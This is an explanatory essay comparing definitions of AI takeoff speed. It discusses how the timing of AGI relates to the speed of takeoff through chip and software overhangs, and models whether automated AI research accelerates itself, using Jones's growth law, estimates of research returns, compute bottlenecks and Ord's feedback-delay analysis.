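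| Definition | What it measures in this history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeoff | AGI in 2031 to superintelligence in 2032 | 1 year |
| The same, if Astra was already AGI | September 2026 to the start of 2032 | More than 5 years |
| Davidson's takeoff | 20 percent of tasks in 2028 to all of them in 2031 | 3 years |
| Christiano's output test | A four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | Slow |
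| Davidson's ratios | Doubling times of 24, 4 and 1 years give ratios of 6 and 4 | Fast |

Christiano's 2018 test and Davidson's ratios give opposite results from the same output figures. The four-year doubling alone makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's test. But each doubling takes at most a quarter as long as the one before, a sharper acceleration than any in Davidson's figures since 1100. Superintelligence also arrives a year before the "slow" doubling ends.

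Suppose the history is the same except that licensing rules keep AI out of most workplaces until 2033. Output grows at 3 percent a year until then and doubles in the year after the rules are lifted. The same machines arrive on the same dates, so Bostrom's takeoff still lasts one year, but by Christiano's test the takeoff is now fast. A headline about "fast takeoff" could refer to either history, and a reader would have to know which definition it used to learn anything about the time between AGI and superintelligence.

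### "Slow" as late or harmless

For a long time the LessWrong writer Raemon assumed that a "slow takeoff" meant one that took more calendar time. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* attributes the confusion partly to the fact that Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both smooth AI progress and a relatively late AGI. Listeners could easily take one belief for the other. Raemon predicts that policymakers will hear "slow takeoff" as meaning that they have plenty of time before AGI. But smooth progress might bring AGI sooner, if early AI systems help to build later ones.

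The word "slow" also makes the scenario sound safe. A commenter on the post remembers people who dismissed Yudkowsky's foom as science fiction and recommended Christiano's "much more sensible" slow view. The commenter would point out that Christiano had described something like the industrial revolution but a hundred times faster, which means a year and a half if the industrial revolution took 150 years. Another commenter thought Christiano had expected more like five to ten years, and added that the change would be far more extreme than the industrial revolution, since it might end with the discovery of a large fraction of all possible technology.

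Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff, expected AI systems well short of AGI to transform the world radically before AGI arrived. He thought believers in a fast takeoff imagined AGI arriving in a world much like that of 2018. On his view, a government that hears "slow" and puts off its preparations until AGI would start years too late.

Raemon proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or with the older "soft" and "hard". Commenters disliked those too, because "smooth" sounds pleasant and each pair reduces a complicated forecast to one of two options. One of them noted that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. The simplest suggestion was to state the unit of time, as in a "months-long" or "years-long" takeoff. Even these terms require a start and an end point. The takeoff in the imagined history lasts years by Davidson's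 definition, but it would last months by Bostrom's if superintelligence came a little earlier.

### Speed and smoothness

Raemon's replacement words describe the shape of progress, not its speed. Astral Codex Ten compares progress that is both gradual and fast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height.

AI has already had episodes of rapid progress in which no single project leapt far ahead of the others. In 2014, a type of image generator called a generative adversarial network could make poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018, such networks were making nearly photographic ones. Each project built on earlier work with modest improvements and more computation.

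A commenter on Raemon's post described a takeoff that would be smooth, short and late. Suppose that superintelligence requires only more computation, about 10^34 operations in training, and that the first AI able to transform the economy requires about 3 × 10^33. Developers could take decades to reach the lower figure, but might then reach the higher one within a year, because it is just over three times as large. Someone who had argued for steady progress and long timelines would have been right about both and still seen a very short takeoff.

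Whether a change looks smooth also depends on what an observer is watching. Planned Obsolescence describes a fast scenario in which AI systems' cognitive abilities rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. Physical technology barely improves for most of that time, then advances by centuries within months. People inside an AI company would see fast, steady progress, while a battery engineer would see almost no progress until a sudden jump.

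Whether a change counts as a discontinuity also depends on the trend it is compared with. Technology advanced faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so an economist extrapolating from the eighteenth would have called the industrial revolution a discontinuity, while one who believed that growth speeds up over the centuries might have called it a continuation. People could disagree about AI in the same way, even after seeing how it developed.

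### The same AGI date with different sequels

Ten years ago, debates about the dangers of AI were often about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Cotra observes that even relative sceptics of the danger now often expect AGI within ten years, or think it is already here. She suspects that many of those who aren't worried expect AGI very early, followed by a very long wait before AI transforms the physical world. If so, the disagreement about timelines is now about how long that transformation will take after AGI arrives.

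Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress at the previous human pace these fields would make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, through better software alone. It then takes only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but it has to automate the physical side of its production too, including chipmaking, so the change takes years. She thinks many sceptics expect AI to speed up scientific research only modestly, or just to keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

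Forecasters could give the same answer to a survey question about the date of AGI and still give very different advice about it. The first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on the rest if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, but coming second would hardly matter if AGI adds half a percentage point to economic growth.

Cotra presents her account of the sceptics as a suspicion and has no poll to support it. Her yardstick also measures impact, so two people with the same expectations about superintelligence could still get different results on it if one thinks factories are slow to build. Her scenarios are therefore limited evidence about foom in the narrow sense.

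### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the date of AGI's arrival is unimportant. It compares AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and changed world politics at once. AGI would have neither property, in its view, so a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

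Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each common definition of AGI. OpenAI's requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and whether a system can do that depends on the world as well as on the AI. However capable a system is, it can't do all of a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people. Definitions that require humanlike understanding are hard to apply because researchers can't easily see what goes on inside a model. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that do well on the tests, whether or not the systems are useful elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to identify the first AGI only in retrospect, if at all.

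Their economic argument is that inventions spread slowly. Electricity and computing took decades to change the economy, because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. They expect the same of AI, whatever it can do in a laboratory.

This is a strong argument against a fast impact takeoff but a weaker one against a fast capabilities takeoff, which needs AI to spread only through the AI industry. Hospitals, for example, could take thirty years to adopt AGI without slowing AI development. Cotra doubts that rules, habits or physical obstacles would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. AI companies are lightly regulated, keen on new technology and already trying to automate as much of their own research as they can.

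Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate objection that this reply doesn't answer. Like holders of the "persistent bottleneck" position, they think limits on computation and data would hold back AI research however quickly companies automated it. They think researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would hold it back too. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, and want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They also treat the two thresholds as separate, writing that the world might have AGI "while being far from recursive self-improvement, or vice versa".

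A threshold can be meaningful even if no one can name the day it was crossed. Historians can't name the day Britain became an industrial country, though its economy in 1850 was plainly different from that of 1750. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a vague threshold is a poor trigger for action. Toner suggests naming the specific development that is expected to matter. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion should forecast fully automated AI research, while someone worried about permanent mass unemployment should forecast AI that is as adaptable as people.

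Cotra's own candidate is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could maintain their power plants, make their chips and keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she thought this might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Its definition is much harder to loosen than AGI's, and she guesses that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast absurd. Even so, she expects a period in which robots and AIs do most of the work, a few people still help, and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage without them.

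## Whether the date of AGI affects the speed of takeoff

A forecaster who learned that AGI would arrive in 2028 rather than 2045 might expect a slower takeoff, because the world would have fewer chips to run AGI on. They might instead expect a faster one, because whatever made AGI easy to build could make superintelligence easy to build too. Which argument is stronger depends largely on why AGI came early.

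### Scarce chips and the overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of some input to AI, usually computing power, that has built up beyond what existing systems can use well. If a company develops AGI while chips are scarce, it can run few copies and has little spare hardware for training a successor. If AGI comes after decades of chip-building, the company may be able to set an enormous number of copies to work on AI research within days.

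If one copy of an AGI needs 20 chips and the world has 10 million suitable ones, half a million copies can run. If the same AGI arrived after the stock of chips had doubled five times, 16 million copies could run. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, expected that if nobody could train AGI by about 2035, there would be enough hardware to run hundreds of millions of the best AI systems of the time. He thought developers might use that hardware to get more out of those systems, which could bring AGI forward by about five years.

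The example assumes that each copy of the later AGI needs no more chips than a copy of the earlier one. If AGI came later because each copy needed 32 times as many chips, there would still be half a million copies. The overhang argument is therefore strongest when something other than computing power delays AGI, such as a missing idea or a ban.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, popularized the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where he wrote that many at the company thought "the safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff. He expected an early AGI to make coordination easier and to slow the takeoff by leaving less of a compute overhang. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn from real systems how to make them safe. He also expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly" even if the transition starts slowly, so his "slow" was relative. In a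 later essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", although he described superintelligence as something still to be built.

Hadshar and Lintz set out the case more fully in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), though neither entirely believed it. They agreed that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be safer still, but thought that delay made a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, were at the frontier, and most took the dangers seriously. Such a group might agree to slow down together at a critical moment. Agreement would be harder with more companies, some of them Chinese.

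A year after his essay, Altman was trying to raise money for a huge expansion of chip manufacturing. Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) that, by Altman's own reasoning, more computing power makes the transition to AGI more dangerous. OpenAI has since designed a chip for running models. Sarah Friar writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that, at its peak, the chip does more work per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public benchmark. That efficiency would let a given power supply run more copies of an AGI.

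One defence of chip-building is that new chips don't create an overhang if developers use them as soon as they leave the factory. AI would then improve steadily, and developers would learn from each system before building the next. This addresses the worry about a sudden jump in capability better than the worry about many copies of AGI running at once, because developers could quickly switch a data centre from answering customers' questions to running AGI researchers.

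Building chips faster may also make AGI arrive sooner. If AGI only needs a training run of a certain size, faster production allows that run sooner, with about the same stock of chips as there would have been at the later date, although the stock then grows faster during takeoff. If AGI requires a new idea, the extra chips mostly add to the stock available when AGI arrives. Lovely's criticism is therefore strongest for people who, like Steven Byrnes, expect AGI to come from a new kind of algorithm.

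### Delay by itself

In a 2024 exchange about Altman's plans, Byrnes used two thought experiments to show that the date of AGI does not determine the speed of takeoff. In the first, everyone on Earth hibernates for twenty years, then wakes up and carries on from where they stopped. This delays AGI by twenty years but does not change how long takeoff lasts. In the second, a century of technical, economic and intellectual progress happens overnight. AGI then arrives the next day, and takeoff lasts about a day.

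Takeoff isn't always faster when AGI arrives later, or slower when it arrives earlier. Delay creates an overhang only if some inputs keep accumulating while another holds AGI back. A hibernation that stopped the chip factories along with the AI laboratories would therefore delay AGI without changing the speed of takeoff.

A temporary ban on large training runs might create a hardware overhang, since chipmakers could keep improving their chips in the meantime. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then returned rapidly to its old trend. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 because the Second World War had diverted industry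 to other work, while engines kept improving. A jet-powered car then broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed, though speeds did not quite return to the earlier trend.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and researchers leave a field they think has no future. A ban on AI would also reduce demand for the chips it depends on. Few people buy jet engines to break speed records, but AI companies are among the main customers for advanced chips, so chip development would probably slow if they stopped buying.

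This is decent evidence against assuming that a pause must end in a leap, but it is less relevant to an AGI that comes late for technical reasons. Progress in fibre-optic cables stalled until engineers could make three design changes at once, and then it caught up with its old trend. AI Impacts set that case aside because no outside event had caused the delay. For a forecaster who thinks a few missing ideas are holding up AGI, the fibre-optic case may be the closer comparison, though the catch-up came from new designs rather than a stockpile of inputs.

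Software efficiency may be a more important overhang than chips. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* ranks it first because there is a lot of room for improvement and AI would use it up quickly. In the model, reducing one overhang increases some of the others. For instance, a company that hurried to AGI before chips piled up might get there with cruder algorithms, which would leave the AGI more to improve.

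### Gradual progress and earlier impact

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse AGI would have almost as much impact as a good one. Strong AI would therefore matter before AGI exists. He writes that slow takeoff seems to mean "a larger impact on the world, sooner".

If two people agree on the date of superintelligence, the one who expects a gradual rise must expect it to begin sooner. But they usually don't agree on the date. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary followed by a conversation between the two, Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff generally place AI's large effects further from the present. Someone who expects smooth progress towards superintelligence in 2060 may well expect less of AI in 2030 than someone who expects a foom in 2031.

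Christiano's claim works better if the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed. Davidson's model holds it fixed while varying the length of the run-up to AGI, which he counts from when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. In the model, shortening the run-up by two years delays AGI by three. For example, if a five-year run-up began in 2035 and ended with AGI in 2040, a three-year run-up would begin in 2040 and end in 2043. AGI comes sooner with the longer run-up because useful AI exists earlier and helps build its successors.

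All this depends on a system just short of AGI being almost as useful as AGI. Yudkowsky thought historical examples suggested otherwise. He repeated his earlier argument that chimpanzees have brains built much like human ones but nowhere near 10 percent of the human effect on the world. He also asked where to find a company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, implying that there wasn't one. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for things like scientific ability, whereas developers will select AI systems for usefulness. He accepted, however, that nuclear weapons were a major exception to his rule. Systems short of AGI now write software and prove theorems, which supports his view that they can be useful. His larger claim that such systems will transform the economy has not yet been confirmed.

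Progress before AGI could also affect the takeoff that follows. If earlier systems have already found the easy software improvements, and companies are already using most of the world's suitable chips, AGI would have less room for quick gains. AGI would then come earlier and takeoff would be slower, as Altman hoped. But AGI would also join a research effort that was already moving very fast.

### Causes that both thresholds share

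Early AGI and a fast takeoff may occur together because they could have the same cause. If better algorithms are easy to find, people reach AGI early, and AGI then finds further improvements easily too.

Davidson's estimates show how strong this effect could be. His central guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations. On that basis, he gave a 50 percent chance that the run-up from AI that can do a fifth of AGI's tasks to AGI itself would last less than three years. If training took 10^31 operations, a hundred-thousandth as many, he would raise the chance to 70 percent, because an AGI that isn't very hard to build can't be much harder to build than the AI at the start of the run-up. These figures cover the years before AGI, but the same reasoning applies afterwards if superintelligence is not much harder to build than AGI.

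Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also expects later timelines to go with slower takeoffs, partly because both thresholds come later if progress is hard. Another reason is that AI will probably automate the faster parts of its own production first, starting with software research, then chip design, then the building of factories. If better software were enough to start an intelligence explosion, one would probably start early. A late one is more likely to depend on building factories, which is slower. Cotra also thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for AI that can automate science. She says so in a footnote to her Planned Obsolescence essay, where she gave her fast and slow scenarios the same starting date to make them easy to compare.

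The link also appears in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group that produced *AI 2027*. In 17 percent of its simulations, AI's improving judgement about research was enough to make each doubling of the speed-up from AI take at most about 70 percent as long as the last. The share was 35 percent among simulations in which AI surpassed the best human programmers in 2027. But the modellers assumed that when AI's coding improves quickly, its research judgement tends to as well, so the link partly reflects that assumption.

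Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, isn't sure the link is real. Part of him thinks a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast computing power will have accumulated and the first methods to work will use it wastefully. This is the overhang argument, which counts against Forethought's reasoning. The shared causes probably matter more if a shortage of computing power is the main obstacle to AGI, since a later AGI would then also need more chips per copy. The overhang could matter more if the main obstacle is a missing idea. Nobody has measured either effect.

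The two arguments have different implications for policy. An early AGI would be a sign that progress is easy, but delaying AGI would not make progress harder. A law that delayed AGI by ten years would therefore not by itself bring the slower takeoff that Forethought associates with late AGI, though it could change how many chips were available when AGI arrived.

### Time before AGI and time during takeoff

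People have until AGI arrives to prepare, and then as long as takeoff lasts to notice what is happening and react. Slow work is better done before AGI, since a university can't train a generation of safety researchers during a six-month takeoff. Forethought points out that AGI in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027 would allow 8 or 18 more years of progress in science and philosophy. Hadshar and Lintz argue that time during takeoff is worth more, because researchers could then experiment on very powerful AI and governments tend to regulate problems they can already see.

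Takeoff speed also affects who prepares. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the research on it. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems will cause similar problems first, so many more people will have a reason to work on them.

A policy can add time before takeoff but shorten takeoff itself. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three months later. That trade is worthwhile only if a month of takeoff is worth less than two months beforehand. Another commenter thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would lose much more than it gained. Both figures are guesses, and if AI Impacts is right that catch-up growth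 is rare, a pause might shorten takeoff by much less than three months.

Another commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company that speeds up AGI to get a slower takeoff gives up time before AGI and risks gaining none during takeoff.

Slowing down during takeoff avoids that exchange. In his essay, Altman expected that AGI developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and Cotra would welcome a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from Kokotajlo's group, would replace the race to superintelligence with about a decade of slower and more transparent development. If chip factories ran at full speed through such a decade, anyone who broke the agreement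 near its end would have far more hardware than someone who broke it at the start.

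## When automated AI research speeds itself up and when it fizzles

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion as an example of the view that fully automating AI research is enough to make AI progress accelerate by itself. Full automation means that AI does all the research and human researchers add nothing. A fully automated company would still need new ideas, and if those got harder to find faster than its AI researchers multiplied, the acceleration would fizzle.

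### The growth law

Economists who study this loop mostly start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In the case of AI, A is the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A increases. L is the amount of research labour, which can be thought of as the number of researchers. δ (delta) is a constant that sets how much progress a given amount of labour produces.

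The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or can't divide it up neatly.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as software improves, and corresponds to rising recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Ideas have also become harder for human researchers to find in computer hardware, farming and drug development, where keeping up the old rate of progress has taken more and more people.

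Full automation changes what L stands for. The researchers are now copies of an AI, and their number depends on how much computing power the company uses to run them, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it:

L = C · A

The unit of C is the computing power that would run one researcher when A equals 1. Putting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

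The derivation holds C fixed because new chips and data centres take years to build, while a company can start using better software almost immediately. More capable AI would also bring in revenue to buy more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

With C fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the same chips can run twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the next ideas are harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, continues at the same exponential rate if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

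The literature uses the letter r for two different summaries of this condition. Most authors, including Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define r as λ/β. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both versions cross 1 where λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the first is 2 and the second is 1.3. Below, r means λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

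### How long acceleration takes

The ratio r determines whether fully automated research accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between the exponents, s = λ − β. Because the growth rate g is proportional to A^s, it changes over time according to dg/dt = s · g². Solving this gives the time until the pace of progress is m times what it was at the start:

t = (1 − 1/m) / (s · g)

If software efficiency is tripling every year when full automation begins, the continuous growth rate g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 a year. At s = 0.5, the pace rises tenfold in 0.9 / (0.5 × 1.1), or about 1.6 years. At s = 0.1, it takes about 8 years, although the research is speeding itself up the whole time.

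The table also shows how long software would take to become a million times as efficient. This factor is an arbitrary stand-in for the unknown distance between AGI and superintelligence.

| s | Time until the pace is ten times as fast | Time until efficiency has risen a millionfold | The same, if automation itself first multiplies the pace by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 2 months |
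| 0.1 | 8.2 years | 6.8 years | 8 months |
| 0 | Never | 12.6 years | 15 months |
| −0.1 | Never | 27 years | 2.7 years |

At s = 0.1, the pace is only about four times its initial level when the millionfold gain is reached. For the pace to increase tenfold, software would have to become ten billion times as efficient, and it might reach physical limits first. Chan and colleagues point out that such limits must eventually bring r below 1, though they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

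The last column matters because automation could suddenly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for error, Chan and colleagues put the number between 2 million and 200 million, provided that expert-level AI takes about as much computing power to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Even if λ is only 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 32 times as fast.

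That figure is probably too generous, because Jones's equation has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that the equation implies enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

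If automation does not bring a large initial jump in the pace of AI progress, acceleration is necessary but not sufficient for a software-driven foom. If it does, AI could improve a great deal in a year or two even while progress was slowing. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both the size of the initial jump and r.

### What the estimates of r show

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the other two intervals start at 0.7 and 0.4, so they include values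 at which progress fizzles.

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates from the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so s is 0.39. They used 4.5 months as the current doubling time for training efficiency. Each doubling would then take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast as it is now after about 17 months. At that pace, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The calculation starts from the present pace, with no jump when research is automated, and leaves out every friction except diminishing returns.

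*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result also depends on what a doubling time of 4.5 months means. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the starting pace, and the pace increases during the first doubling, the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. In both cases, the pace is ten times its starting value nine tenths of the way to infinity, which is at about 17 months in the first case and 15 in the second.

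The value of λ is a more serious problem. Jones's equation normally assumes λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. A value of 1.40 would mean doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, the historical record constrains the ratio of λ to β much more tightly than either number. Halving both would leave r unchanged at about 1.4 but halve s, so reaching the tenfold pace would take about twice as long. The estimate of 17 months is therefore much less certain than the claim that r is above 1, which is itself uncertain.

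Counting papers has drawbacks too. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique that came largely from computer vision, so papers on language leave out some of the work that produced it. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count that includes academic research might give a higher r, because effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Chan and colleagues note that the estimate could also be too high, because computing power grew very quickly over the same period and some of the improvements credited to researchers may have been possible only because of it. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

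Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring OpenAI's inputs directly. Its spending on compute had been growing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, r is just under 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects other published estimates of r. One from computer chess has a central value of 0.83, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4. The estimates share methods and often data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They make self-accelerating research plausible, but they don't clearly show that r is above 1.

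### The four frictions

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could hold the loop back. The equation already includes one, diminishing returns, and they think the limited evidence suggests it would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The equation leaves out the other three: shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time however clever the researchers are.

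Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If careful thinking, such as choosing better experiments or designing smaller ones, lets them use fewer chips, then extra AI researchers remain useful even when the supply of chips is fixed. Economists would call labour and compute substitutes in this case. If every good idea needs its own large test, the two are complements, and most of the extra researchers wait for chips.

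Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the growth law. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AIs contribute, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

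Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. A simple model of their choices gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But the companies' AI models also grew, and testing an idea near the frontier takes more compute when frontier models are larger. Better algorithms don't offset this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for final models in the same proportion. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier-sized experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding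 researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

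When σ = 1, the case between substitutes and complements, extra labour always helps, but by less than it would if compute grew too. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input. If only labour grows, the effective r is then a third of the usual figure, which puts all their estimates below 1. This is the most direct challenge to Chan and colleagues' calculation, and it uses the same estimates of r.

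A compute bottleneck could still allow a large burst of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example where labour and compute are mild complements, with σ at about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress about 30 times as fast. At that pace, ten years of progress would take four months. Diminishing returns would then slow progress, but AI might already have passed the threshold of superintelligence.

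Data shortages would affect some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by training models through trial and error. The same method suits AI research, because an AI can change a program, run it and see whether the change helped, whereas an experiment in biology may take weeks and give an unclear result.

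Tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research, just as waiting for experiments does. A fully automated laboratory has no such tasks by definition, so they affect how quickly a company reaches full automation. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They have no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow research.

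A related bottleneck can remain even after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of its own training than others. If two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them, the run will always need at least half as much computing power as before. Some parts, such as the code that runs on the chips, may also have little room left for improvement. AI progress might therefore come in "growth spurts" that look like the start of an explosion and then stall.

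Training runs, which can take three months or more, could limit how quickly automated AI research speeds up. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same capability with less training. They found no direct evidence on how much of the delay companies could avoid this way.

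### The time for one round of feedback

Ord shows how much these delays matter. The growth law treats improvement as continuous, so each improved AI contributes to the next one immediately. If s is positive, the growth law has a vertical asymptote, reaching infinity 1/(s · g) after the start, which is 1.8 years in the example with s = 0.5. Ord, like others in the field, expects the equation to stop matching reality before then.

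In practice, improvements come in rounds. An AI helps to design a successor, the company trains and installs it, and the successor helps to design the next AI. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs work on doubling the speed of computers, and each doubling also doubles the speed at which the AIs work. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

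This works only because the rounds shrink towards zero. If no round can take less than three months, at most four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the gains. The rounds must also shrink quickly enough. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on get as short as you like, but their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date.

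The size of the gain in each round hardly matters for an asymptote. Adding the same small amount every time is enough if the generation time shrinks fast enough. Li and colleagues similarly find that, in the equation Chan and colleagues use, any fixed delay before improvements take effect prevents the rise to infinity.

Progress can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. Ord's simplest example is:

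dA/dt = A · log(A)

Here A could be the number of AI researchers, whose individual contributions rise slowly as they share their discoveries. The growth rate, log(A), keeps rising, but slowly enough that A is finite at every date. If A starts at 10 and reaches 100 after some period, it reaches 10,000 after a second equal period and 100 million after a third. Ord considers this kind of growth a narrow special case in continuous equations. When feedback takes time, however, it is the normal result of a strong feedback loop whose generation time can't approach zero.

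Foom can happen without an asymptote, because superintelligence is a finite distance from AGI. Suppose again that superintelligence requires a millionfold gain in efficiency and that each round takes three months. If each round doubles efficiency, getting there takes twenty rounds, or five years. If each round multiplies efficiency by ten, it takes six rounds, or a year and a half. If the gains grow from tenfold to a hundredfold to a thousandfold, it takes three rounds, or nine months. Ord's result rules out the most extreme mathematical version of an intelligence explosion, but it still allows a takeoff that lasts months.

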